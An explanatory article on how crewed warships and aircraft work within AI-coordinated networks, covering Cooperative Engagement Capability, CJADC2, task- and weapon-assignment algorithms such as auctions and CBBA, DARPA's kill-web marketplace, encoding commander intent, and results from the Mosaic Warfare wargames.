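# Human-machine teaming in ship and aircraft operations: crewed ships and aircraft in AI-coordinated networks

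## What does it mean for a crewed ship or aircraft to be part of a network?

In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems work together and depend on each other to finish a task. In ship and aircraft operations, the people are captains, pilots, their crews and the commanders above them. The software combines reports from many sensors, proposes plans and, in some trials, assigns tasks. A modern warship or military aircraft rarely fights using only its own sensors. Radio connects it to other ships, aircraft, sensors and command posts, and each of these that sends and receives data in the shared network is a node. Coordinating software is software that proposes or assigns tasks across several nodes, whether or not it uses machine learning. A captain or pilot in such a network commands a craft that is also part of a larger system, and may receive plans made elsewhere. The United States publishes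 more about these networks than other countries do, so most documented examples are American.

### One air-defence event

A destroyer on the edge of a carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier with its aircraft and escorting ships) off a hostile coast might detect a small, fast object. The destroyer's radar measures the object's range, bearing and elevation, and perhaps its Doppler shift, which gives its closing speed. One measurement is of little use, so software combines successive measurements into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, motion and identity.

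The destroyer shares the track over a data link, a radio connection that carries tracks, orders and status between nodes. Link 16 is the standard data link among the United States and its NATO allies. Its participants transmit in assigned time slots and send messages in fixed formats. A ship mostly reports finished tracks over Link 16, each derived from its own radar. Two ships watching the same object may therefore report two tracks, and software or an operator has to work out that both represent one object.

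The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) goes further and shares the radar measurements themselves. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by its designers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, explains that every ship receives every other ship's unfiltered measurements and computes a composite track from all of them, giving more weight to the more accurate radars. If a headland hides the object from the destroyer, the track continues on measurements from elsewhere.

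In the textbook case of two radars with independent errors, combining their measurements gives a smaller error than either radar has alone. Each measurement gets a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, and the combined error is 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). If one radar is good to 100 metres and another to 50, the better one counts four times as much and the combined error is about 45 metres. This only works if the ships' data on their positions and radar directions agree, because a constant misalignment does not average away. CEC therefore compares local and remote measurements and corrects for the difference, a process its designers call gridlock.

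Next, the track needs an identity. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a coded radio query, and a friendly craft's transponder automatically replies with the correct code. A correct reply is good evidence that the craft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since an enemy missile, a civilian aircraft without military equipment and a friendly jet with a broken transponder can all fail to send the correct code. CEC feeds IFF replies into the composite track and adds rules about speed and about position relative to borders and airways. An operator on one ship, called the net control unit, enters these rules and every CEC ship applies them. All the ships should therefore reach the same classification, but a badly chosen rule would also affect them all.

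Battle management means directing forces during combat, including deciding which unit acts on what and when. Around a US carrier, the air defence commander, a captain aboard one of the escorts, does this for everything in the sky. According to TWZ's *Older destroyers taking on Navy air defense commander role as cruisers disappear*, this commander's ship must track every object in the air and can call on all the group's air-defence assets. The role can also move between ships. When one group's cruiser dropped out of a deployment in 2024, the Navy transferred the cruiser's air-defence team to a destroyer, USS Daniel Inouye. Good equipment and an expert team don't rule out error. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, a recently upgraded cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18.

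The commander may send a fighter to look at the object or order a ship to shoot. If the ship in the best position to shoot has not detected the target, CEC can cue its radar to concentrate on a small patch of sky, because the network already has the object's position. With a modern phased-array radar, a single high-power look can be enough to detect it. The ship can also fire a Standard Missile-2 without detecting the target itself and guide the missile most of the way on another ship's radar data. The designers call this engagement on remote data and describe it as "essentially transparent" to the people at the consoles.

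A navy would want that because the horizon limits how far a ship's radar can see. A radar 20 metres above the water can see a missile flying at a height of 5 metres up to roughly 28 kilometres away, and at 300 metres per second the missile covers that distance in about a minute and a half. A radar on an aircraft sees much farther. *Mountain Top* (1997), another account from the same laboratory, describes a scheme in which CEC links aircraft radars into the network so that ships and land units can engage cruise missiles beyond their own horizon.

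### From air-defence experiments to CJADC2

*History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) dates the Navy's programme for coordinating air defence across a battle group to 1977, and CEC came out of that work. The theory came later, in the 1990s, under the name network-centric warfare, which Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka publicised in a 1998 article. Its supporters argued that connecting forces improves information sharing, that sharing improves what everyone knows, that common knowledge lets units coordinate themselves, and that a force that coordinates itself fights better. CEC is good evidence for the early steps of that argument, at least in air defence. The step from common knowledge to self-coordination is much less certain, because two captains looking at the same picture can both shoot at the same missile, or each leave it to the other.

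CEC is a mature system. The Navy tested a prototype at sea in 1990 and sent a battle group equipped with the system to the Mediterranean in 1994. The Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR) Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* dates its first operational use to September 1996 and full capability to May 2005. The department plans 380 units and lists Australia, Canada and Japan as partners. Carriers, cruisers, destroyers, E-2 radar aircraft and a mobile Marine Corps ground unit use versions of CEC, according to Kunstmann's *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (2025).

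In the 1995 account, the people who built the system promised every ship the same detailed picture. But the programme's 2019 baseline listed a shortfall in "track file concurrence", which needed software fixes, and cybersecurity weaknesses in equipment already at sea. At the end of 2023, the Department of Defense still counted interoperability with other systems as a technical risk. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, called the 2019 follow-on testing of the E-2D aircraft's version inadequate because the Navy had departed from the approved test plan. CEC has worked well enough for the Navy to keep buying it for decades, but engineers still have to maintain the identical picture.

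CEC connects certain ships and aircraft for one kind of fight. In 2019 the Pentagon set a much larger aim of connecting forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. In 2023 it added allies and named the idea Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). CJADC2 is a concept meant to guide many separate purchases, not a single system. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes the practice that CJADC2 is supposed to end. Analysts in operations centres read data from several systems and retype it into another, which the military calls the "swivel chair" method.

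The original slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this as unrealistic and unhelpful. An October 2024 document instead lists twelve functions, including tracking targets over time, generating and selecting courses of action (candidate plans for who does what, in what order and with what support), and managing authorities such as rules of engagement. GAO found no framework for judging whether the services' spending is helping to achieve any of this, and several regional commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. GAO lists all three of its recommendations as open. Sharing data with allies also faces obstacles. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) recommended that the Pentagon write a policy with standards for tagging and labelling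 the data that partners exchange. China is pursuing a counterpart called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (2024).

Project Overmatch is the Navy's contribution to CJADC2. Admiral Michael Gilday, then the head of the Navy, founded it in October 2020 to speed up commanders' decisions and keep communications working under attack. The Navy tested it with the Carl Vinson carrier group and then extended it to other ships, according to *More Navy ships get Overmatch networking following Carl Vinson tests* (Demarest, 2024). By January 2026, more than 80 ships were deploying with Overmatch tools, according to *Anticipating the Future Fight* (Chen, 2026), a Navy news story. That count includes any ship with at least one Overmatch product and doesn't show how many of the tools each ship has or how much of the software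 uses AI.

In Chen's story, Commander Rebecca Adams, who leads the fielding, said that sending out tools ahead of the usual acquisition cycle brings risks, including a lack of robust training. Her team trained 590 sailors in 2025, or about seven for each ship in the Navy's count, though people trained in earlier years would add to that. In June 2026 the Navy moved Overmatch into a larger office for mission systems, where it acts as a rapid-development cell. *New Program Manager takes over Project Overmatch*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, adds that the project delivered tools during Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

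The Army has moved further from experiment to purchase with its own Next Generation Command and Control. On 30 September 2026 it gave the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to help field the software, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026).

### Sharing data, recommending actions, assigning tasks

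Announcements about these programmes tend not to distinguish between three degrees of coordination, which are at very different stages of development. Data sharing has been in service for decades. Software that recommends actions is in service at headquarters, but the AI versions aboard ships are mostly prototypes. Software that assigns tasks to several craft is experimental.

CEC managed its data sharing in 1995 with statistical filters and hand-written rules, running on thirty commercial microprocessors per ship. Machine learning mainly adds the ability to recognise objects in camera images or odd behaviour among hundreds of tracks. In October 2026 the Navy ordered a system of this kind from Applied Intuition for five destroyers. It will combine cameras and infrared sensors, classify nearby vessels and warn the bridge about any on a dangerous course. The Vanguard USA's headline, *Navy fields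 Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers*, is slightly premature, since the award is a contract to install the system, and the earlier prototype gathered training data without running production AI on the ships.

Iris, a tool from the company Rebellion Defense, falls between describing and recommending. It flags contradictions, such as an object that identifies itself as an airliner but is too small and slow to be one, or an oil tanker moving faster than any tanker ever has. It also predicts where a target will go and helps sailors assign weapons to it. The Navy planned to test prototypes on two warships in 2026, according to Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025).

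The use of software to recommend actions predates the current interest in AI. The 1995 design for CEC let the net control unit switch on automated engagement recommendations, which the software calculated for the whole force and showed to each ship. Newer tools draw on far more data and work mostly at headquarters. The largest is the Maven Smart System, for which Palantir is the main software contractor. It combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one display, where users identify targets, weigh ways of responding and follow the results, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign, or about 340 a day.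 These figures are evidence of speed and wide adoption, but they don't include an error rate or how often officers rejected a suggestion.

GAO's audit gives a simpler example of the benefit. Planners at US Central Command used to get a proposed operation from one group of staff and the supply situation from another, then combine the two in documents and slides to check whether the plan was feasible. After the Pentagon joined the two data systems, planners could see a supply problem as soon as they drew up a course of action and change the plan immediately.

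Two admirals have given different accounts of how far the Navy has got with this at its Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters that run fleets. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza spoke in the future tense about AI that would foresee an enemy's moves and recommend courses of action, as Taylor reported in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (2026). Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner described AI for generating courses of action as already active there, according to ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook*, which relays another outlet's report from the same month. Both could be right if some centres have early versions. Neither account includes performance figures, so the evidence supports little more than saying that the AI is in early use.

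With assignment, the software issues the task, such as giving a track to a particular ship or sending an aircraft to a particular place. It may choose by solving an optimisation problem or by running a kind of auction among the nodes. CEC has done something like this for sensors since the 1990s, because a cue can take up some of a ship's radar time without an operator's request. However, the ship's own combat system acts on the cue only if the track meets criteria set on board and the radar has time and energy to spare.

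On the public evidence, none of the fielded systems described here lets software routinely give orders to a crewed ship or aircraft. In November 2026, Military Embedded Systems reported that mission autonomy software had coordinated several collaborative combat aircraft in flight, but these are uncrewed, semi-autonomous US Air Force jets intended to fly with crewed fighters.

### The captain and the pilot inside someone else's plan

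Data sharing alone changes a captain's job. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) presents a planning tool that maps where up to eight Aegis cruisers could engage low-flying missiles using one another's data. A battle group commander can then position ships for the best group coverage, which may not be where a captain would choose to be for the ship's own defence. The captain may also have to fire at something the ship's own sensors have never detected. The crew can check where the data came from on a CEC display, which shows the sensors contributing to a track, the track's history and the identification rules in force. However, this does not replace checking the target with an independent sensor.

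Pilots have long received orders through a network. A controller on a ship or a radar aircraft can send a fighter crew a target assignment as a Link 16 message, and the crew can reply that they will or cannot comply. People write both the order and the reply. If coordinating software began to write such orders, the message in the cockpit could look the same, and the pilot would need another way to tell whether a person or software had written it.

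Experts disagree about whether any of this should be called a "team". *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, by a committee of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, holds that a machine counts as a team member only if it and the people depend on each other and it acts with some autonomy. A rifle or a map does not qualify, and CEC's track processing probably doesn't either. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the team metaphor because he thinks it misleads users about what they are getting, and he prefers the term "supertools". The committee kept the word "team", but it conceded that the AI of its day fell well short of a good teammate and stressed that the word does not imply that people and machines have equal authority.

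A list that the committee takes from a NATO working group is more useful to a captain. It sets out what a person needs in order to have meaningful control over an AI system: freedom to choose, the ability to affect what the system does, time to step in, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. Shared data doesn't limit the captain's freedom to choose, but it moves much of the evidence off the ship. A recommendation may save time, or use it up if the crew has to work out where the advice came from. Automatic assignment directly affects the freedom to choose, because a captain who is formally free to refuse a task may lack both the time and the wider information needed to refuse it with good reason.

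Frequent software updates make a ship's behaviour in the network harder to predict. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in May that it had delivered the first version of the Navy's common combat system for surface ships, with updates to follow every six months, so a ship's behaviour may change during a single captain's tour. The captain must also be ready to fight without the network. Writing from the viewpoint of a destroyer's second-in-command, Babick argues in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that shipboard AI has to run on the ship's own hardware, because an enemy may jam the links and transmitting can give away the ship's position.

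## How does software decide which ship or aircraft does what?

The software scores how useful each available ship or aircraft would be for each task, rules out pairings that are impossible or not allowed, and chooses the set of remaining pairings with the highest total score. For example, a carrier group may need to escort the carrier, search an area for a submarine and follow a suspicious ship. Some pairings would be ruled out because an aircraft may lack the fuel to reach the area and return, a ship's weapons may not reach far enough, or a unit may not have permission to do the job. The software revises the plan when something changes, such as a new track or a breakdown.

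If software recalculates the plan every minute, a tiny change in one score can make two ships swap tasks, and the next change can make them swap back. Designers can discourage this by penalizing changes to tasks already under way or by freezing the next few minutes of the plan. Planners of Tomahawk cruise missile strikes prepare for failure by naming backup launch ships.

### Three craft and three tasks

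Mathematicians call the choosing step the assignment problem. Let vᵢⱼ be the value of craft i doing task j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the plan gives task j to craft i and 0 if it doesn't. The software looks for the plan that will

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

while giving each craft at most one task (Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every i) and each task to at most one craft (Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every j). A limit that forbids a pairing fixes its xᵢⱼ at 0.

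Here are some invented values for the carrier group:

| | Escort | Search | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Frigate | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Patrol aircraft | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Assigning the largest value first, which computer scientists call a greedy method, can miss the best plan. With this method, the destroyer escorts (10), the aircraft tracks (6) and the frigate has to search (2), for a total of 18. In the best plan, the destroyer searches (9), the frigate escorts (8) and the aircraft tracks (6), for a total of 23. The destroyer is the best escort, but the frigate is nearly as good at escorting and much worse at searching. Swapping the two ships therefore loses 2 points on the escort and gains 7 on the search.

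Three craft and three tasks allow only six full plans, but twenty craft and twenty tasks allow more than two quintillion. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best plan without trying them all. The number of steps it takes grows roughly with the cube of the number of craft. A laptop can handle thousands of craft this way, so a navy has enough computing power for the basic problem.

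Now suppose the destroyer's captain has the right to refuse a task and refuses to search. The software rules out that pairing, and the best remaining plan has the destroyer escort and the frigate search. This plan scores 18, which is 5 points lower than before the refusal. It also gives the frigate a job it does badly, although its crew did nothing to cause the change. The frigate's captain may see only that the order has changed.

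The harm from wrong scores is harder to see. Suppose nobody has reported a fault that cuts the frigate's true escort value from 8 to 1. The software still chooses the plan it scores at 23, but that plan now delivers only 9 + 1 + 6 = 16. The greedy method would, by luck, have found a plan worth 18. The solver worked correctly from a table that was wrong. Such errors don't simply cancel out across a large fleet, because choosing the highest total favours pairings whose scores are too high. The software therefore tends to use overrated craft and pass over underrated ones.

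### When several weapons can share a target

Assigning weapons is harder than assigning escorts, because a commander may want to fire two missiles at one target. In the weapon-target assignment problem, each target j has a value wⱼ, and weapon i has a probability pᵢⱼ of destroying it. In air defence, the value is usually that of whatever the incoming missile threatens. If shots succeed or fail independently, the aim is to

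minimise Σⱼ wⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

where each weapon goes to at most one target. The product is the probability that target j survives every shot at it, so the sum is the value that the defenders expect to be left facing.

If one missile is heading for a carrier worth 10 and another for a supply ship worth 6, an interceptor with a 70% chance of a hit is worth 7 against the first missile and 4.2 against the second. With two such interceptors, software that chose the higher score for each would send both at the first missile, where the second interceptor adds only 2.1 because it matters only if the first misses. Firing both at the first missile leaves an expected loss of 0.9 + 6 = 6.9, while firing one at each leaves 3 + 1.8 = 4.8.

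The value of a shot therefore depends on every other shot at the same target. The Hungarian algorithm doesn't work here because it needs a fixed table of scores. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved the problem NP-complete, according to *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014). Nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case of an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. The 2014 paper also found a way to handle small raids. If the number of targets stays fixed, software can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in a reasonable time, however many weapons there are.

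NP-completeness describes the worst case, and practical methods have improved a great deal. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no existing exact method could solve even problems with 20 weapons and 20 targets. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) scaled their method to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. They also found exact answers in seconds to problems that had taken hours. Their method starts with a few promising groups of weapons for each target, adds groups only when they could improve the plan, and discards sets of plans that provably cannot include the best one.

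That solution is for the static problem, in which the values and probabilities do not change. A ship under attack may prefer to fire one interceptor, see whether it hits, and fire a second only if it misses. Against a single missile, this gives the same 91% chance of at least one hit as firing two together, but uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of 2. It also needs time between the shots, and a sea-skimming missile that crosses the horizon a minute and a half before impact may not leave enough. The software then has to weigh firing now against waiting for a later shot it may not get, and it has to do so again each time the situation changes.

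### Solving in one place or bidding across the network

A central solver collects every score, computes the plan and sends out the tasks. It can find the best plan if its information is complete, and it can enforce limits that involve several craft. But it depends on one computer and the links to it. Each craft also has to report its fuel, weapons and position, and these transmissions take up bandwidth and can reveal where the craft is.

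An auction spreads the work out. Bertsekas's *Auction Algorithms* describes one version, in which craft bid for tasks by raising their prices, as naturally suited to parallel computation. The prices are only numbers in the calculation. In the carrier group, every task starts at a price of zero. Escort is worth 10 to the destroyer, and its next choice, search, is worth 9. The destroyer's software can therefore raise the price of escort by 1 before search becomes the better choice. It bids that 1 plus a small fixed increment, say 0.25, which brings the price to 1.25. The frigate would still gain 6.75 from escort, against 2 from search, so it raises the price to 6.25. At that price the destroyer does better by searching, so it bids for search. The aircraft takes tracking, and the auction ends after four bids with the 23-point plan. With whole-number values, the result is always optimal if the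 increment is smaller than 1 divided by the number of craft.

The auction works because the price of escort tells the destroyer how badly the frigate's alternatives compare. Someone still has to keep the prices, however, and every bidder needs to know them. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed the auctioneer for fleets of autonomous vehicles. Their consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) lets each vehicle hold several tasks in order, called a bundle, and repeats two phases:

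1. Each vehicle builds its bundle greedily. It adds the task that would raise its own score most, provided that its bid beats the highest bid it has heard for that task.
2. Vehicles pass their lists of winners and winning bids to their neighbours. A vehicle that finds it has been outbid drops the task, along with every task it added afterwards, because the scores of those later tasks assumed that it would do the lost one.

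The process stops when no list changes. Choi and colleagues proved that it reaches a plan in which no two vehicles claim the same task, even when the vehicles disagree about the situation. But such a plan can still send the destroyer to chase a false track, if the destroyer believes the track is real and wins the task.

In problems where values are added together, CBBA's plan is guaranteed to be worth at least half as much as the best one. The carrier group shows why the guarantee isn't higher. If each craft can hold only one task, the destroyer wins escort with a bid of 10 against the frigate's 8. The frigate then takes search, and the total is 18, or 78% of the best. A CBBA bid carries only the bidder's own score for a task, so the bids for escort don't show that the frigate is of little use for anything else.

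Both guarantees require diminishing returns, meaning that a task must never become more valuable to a vehicle because of the other tasks already in its bundle. Real operations easily break this condition. For example, searching both halves of a strait may be worth more than twice as much as searching one, because a submarine can slip through the unsearched half. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) describes the same problem with satellites. Its realistic scheduling score violated the condition, so the designers had to "warp" the bids before the satellites exchanged them. Warping lets the satellites agree, but the bids no longer equal each satellite's expected contribution.

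The guaranteed minimum also no longer applies when the aim is to minimise the total distance travelled, for which CBBA's guarantees are much weaker. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) tested this aim in 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots. CBBA's median plan was 81–84% as efficient as the best possible, and some plans fell below 65%. A new method that let robots bid for clusters of nearby tasks reached about 97%. The robots were identical and could all communicate with one another, so a mixed force with poor radio links would be a harder case. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) notes that damaged links can materially worsen decentralised plans.

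CBBA also assumes that one vehicle is enough for each task, an assumption that fails when weapons can share a target. In *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), from a project that includes Australia's defence research organisation, each craft bids the amount by which one more weapon would reduce the expected loss. The craft exchange all their bids, accept the largest and delete any other bid that involves the same weapon or target, since its value may now be wrong. They then accept the largest remaining bid, and so on. The team proved that the improvements from the accepted bids add up exactly, so the craft can accept many bids in a single round and transmit less.

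In the two-missile example, one ship wins the first missile with a bid of 7. The other ship's equal bid for that missile disappears, but its bid of 4.2 for the second missile stands, so the ships reach the best plan in one round. In general, the method stops when no single reassignment can improve the plan, even though two changes at once might. It also waits for bids from every craft before it updates the plan, which is awkward for crews that want to stay silent.

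A central computer can share the planning with individual ships and aircraft. In *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026), each robot calculates the cost of the bundles of tasks it could take on, and a central solver picks a compatible set. The robots never share the models they use to calculate those costs. This would suit a crewed ship, whose crew know more about its faults than a distant computer does. It would also give the crew influence over the plan, because a captain who wants to keep the ship free can report a high cost.

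### DARPA's marketplace for military capabilities

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built this kind of market, called Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK), for forces under different commands. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, and armed forces have usually fixed in advance which units perform each step. ACK instead assembles the chain on demand from whatever sensors, weapons and supporting units are available on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

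Units that need something are consumers in this market, and units that can provide it are suppliers. According to DARPA's *ACK*, the consumer's software connects to a "Capability Marketplace" through a service called a Virtual Liaison. Consumers and suppliers exchange bids and offers in a shared language adapted from commercial e-commerce software. For example, an Army unit might request an attack on a radar by a certain time, and an aircraft, a ship and a jamming unit might each offer to carry it out.

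Suppliers describe the effect they can deliver without revealing how they would deliver it. This protects secret capabilities and spares the consumer a lot of detail. Tim Grayson, who ran DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, told a conference that an available asset "raises its hand" and that the user needn't care how it gets there, according to C4ISRNET. The aim was to find a "good enough" option quickly. ACK left route planning to a separate DARPA programme, so an offer could look sound in the marketplace but need a flight path through closed airspace. A commander who sees only the promised effect would also find it hard to notice that the offer rests on a bad assumption.

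ACK took part in an Air Force demonstration held from 31 August to 4 September 2020 with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. According to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), ACK analysed thousands of options for an air commander facing incoming cruise missiles, then recommended a set of units and a "play", a ready-made way of directing them. After the commander selected the play, ACK passed it to other systems, which used automated messages and Link 16 cues to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles.

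A person made one decision, and machines passed the resulting instructions to several units. The demonstration is good evidence that software can connect a recommendation to live forces in this way, but it does little to show that the recommendation was good. Many of the thousands of options may have been poor, and DARPA did not compare the chosen play with what an experienced staff would have done.

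BAE Systems wrote some of ACK's software with Carnegie Mellon University and Uncharted Software. Their software tracks the progress of planned tasks and generates options for fitting in new ones. Seapower's *DARPA Selects BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning* reports BAE's claim that the software takes a fraction of a second to add each new target to a plan with hundreds of missions. Inserting a task is quicker than rebuilding the plan and disturbs fewer crews, but it can preserve an early choice that no longer makes sense.

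The hardest problem on DARPA's list was comparing values across commands. If a destroyer leaves its search to help the Army, the Army gains and the Navy loses, and each has scored its missions on its own scale. A marketplace can match offers to requests, but a senior commander has to decide how much one commander's 9 is worth on another's scale.

### Turning a commander's intent into numbers

Commanders issue an intent, a short statement of what an operation is for and what should be true when it ends, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. Somebody has to turn that intent into weights and limits before a solver can use it.

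Some of a commander's instructions are easy to convert into terms the software can use. "Stay out of those territorial waters" becomes a limit that rules out certain routes. "Protect the carrier first, and find the submarine if you can" becomes a pair of weights. A common method multiplies a task's importance, which the commander sets, by how well a particular craft would do it, based on data about range, sensors and readiness. The solver always stays within the limits, but it will sacrifice a weighted goal for a large enough gain elsewhere.

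In the example of the two incoming missiles, changing the weights can change the plan even when the ships' order of priority stays the same. A commander has said that the carrier comes first, and a staff officer enters 10 for the carrier and 6 for the supply ship. With these weights, the solver assigns one interceptor to each missile, which leaves a 30% chance of a hit on the carrier. Firing both interceptors at the missile heading for the carrier would cut that chance to 9% but leave the supply ship undefended. If the supply ship's weight stays at 6, the solver will choose this second plan only when the carrier's weight is above 20.

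The staff officer could instead set a limit that no plan may leave more than a 10% chance of a hit on the carrier. This matches the commander's words better. But if one interceptor fails, no plan satisfies the limit, and the solver returns nothing unless someone has decided beforehand which limits it may relax.

The formula is also risk-neutral, which many commanders are not. It adds up expected losses, so it treats a 30% chance of losing 10 points as equal to a certain loss of 3. Plans must also weigh missiles against damage, because a ship that fires everything at today's raid has nothing left for tomorrow's. Mammadov and colleagues add the cost of each weapon to the expected loss in a single total, which requires deciding how much damage to a ship one missile is worth. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) treats the two as separate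 objectives. Its solver would look for the Pareto frontier, the set of plans in which saving more missiles always means accepting more damage. A person then chooses among those plans and needs enough time to do so.

The reason for an order is the hardest part to encode in software. If a destroyer is searching an area so that a convoy can pass at noon, and the convoy is delayed until evening, a captain who knows the purpose can see that the search can wait and the destroyer can do something else first. A solver that has only a priority score for the search will keep the destroyer on it until someone changes the score.

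DARPA's RSPACE programme, whose aims are set out in the agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), developed planning software that let operators choose how much to automate and then change the results by hand. The tools were also meant to track progress towards the commander's intent during the operation, so they could show that a plan was failing even if it was on schedule.

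A tool could also show how much a weight would have to change before the plan changed. In the three-craft example, the best plan would keep the destroyer beside the carrier only if the commander's weight on escorting rose to more than 3.5 times its current value, so a rough guess at that weight is good enough. The interceptor plan changes if the carrier's weight slightly more than doubles, so that weight is worth debating before anyone fires.

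### Where learned models and language models enter

Nothing described so far requires machine learning. Its most natural use is to estimate the solver's inputs, such as the chance that an interceptor will hit, how long a ship will take to arrive or what type of vessel a track represents. The optimisation stays the same, but the errors become harder to foresee. A model may be accurate in the conditions it was trained on but badly wrong in unusual weather or against a new weapon, and the solver will then base its plan on the mistake, as it did with the frigate's 8.

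Learned models can also guide the search for a plan. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a variant of CBBA in which a neural network that processes maps of connected points helps each robot build its bundle. The robots travelled shorter distances on average as the number of tasks grew. Exchanging bids can still prevent two robots from claiming the same task, but the robots are proven to reach agreement only if the learned scores show diminishing returns.

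Language models are useful at the start and end of the process, which are in ordinary language. One could read an operations order, draft the list of tasks, weights and limits, and write the optimisation program. It could then explain to a captain why the frigate's task has changed. The risk is that the draft contains many decisions. "Keep a ship close to the carrier" has to become a specific distance, which must be either a fixed limit or a preference the solver can trade off against other goals. A language model will make both choices, and the draft will look just as tidy if the commander would have disagreed with them.

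A language model can also write a course of action without using a solver. This is attractive when the plan depends on deception, timing or an enemy's likely reaction, which are hard to put in a table. But such a plan has no total to compare with other plans and no weights for a staff officer to question. An explanation written afterwards may not describe how the model arrived at the plan.

With either approach, a separate conventional program can check the plan for fuel, range and permissions, but not whether 10 was the right weight for the carrier. If the model drafts the weights, a staff officer who knows what the commander meant has to read them before the solver runs.

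## How well has AI coordination done in wargames and trials?

In published trials, planning software has made plans much faster than military staff. There is less evidence that the plans are better. The strongest result comes from a 2025 US Air Force experiment, in which 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of people's plans. However, several conditions favoured the software. Nearly all the trials took place in simulations, and most of the figures come from the organisations that ran the trials.

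### The Mosaic Warfare wargames

In *Mosaic Warfare* (2020), Clark, Patt and Schramm made an early, detailed proposal for using software to coordinate a whole force. DARPA paid for the study, and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, published it. The researchers argued that the United States relies on too few ships and aircraft, each expensive and built to do many jobs. They would replace some of these with larger numbers of simpler craft, many uncrewed, which commanders could combine differently for each task. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed surface vessels might replace three destroyers.

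The units in a force like this can be combined in more ways than a human staff could compare, so the researchers proposed combining human command with machine control. The commander decides on the overall approach and enters the tasks, an estimate of the enemy's strength and a list of the units that the software may use. The software queries each unit about what it can contribute, simulates different combinations and presents one or more courses of action. The commander picks one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again. A human staff would send out the orders at first, but the software could take over once commanders trusted it.

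The researchers tested the idea in three wargames set in about 2035. The players had to evacuate civilians during a conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo, confront a regional power attacking its neighbours, and disable a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. One team had the forces that the Pentagon already intended to buy, and planned its operations in the usual way. The mosaic team had the control software and the new kind of force, which was about as strong overall.

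That software did not exist, so the researchers wrote a simple substitute. OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019) describes it as "not a true AI, but rather a heuristic", a practical shortcut that doesn't guarantee the best answer. The substitute took bids for the tasks in order of priority, much like the auctions described earlier, and gave the players three plans to choose from. It scored each plan with a model based on Lanchester's equations, First World War formulas for how two forces wear each other down.

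The mosaic team issued orders sooner and carried out more actions at once. In the third game, both teams tried to attack in many places across the western Indian Ocean at the same time, but only the mosaic team succeeded. It lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the conventional team's. The conventional team spent so long planning its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth.

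These results don't show how much the software helped, because the mosaic team also had a different force and more people. In the third game, returning players on the conventional team left more decisions to the crewed units under them, and the gap between the two teams' number of actions narrowed. That suggests some of the mosaic team's advantage came from delegation, which doesn't require AI.

The rules also cut a team's effectiveness by up to 40% if it took a long time to choose a plan, and in a few cases a larger and better force lost because of this penalty. Speed may matter that much in a real battle, but the games assumed it does, so their results can't be evidence for it.

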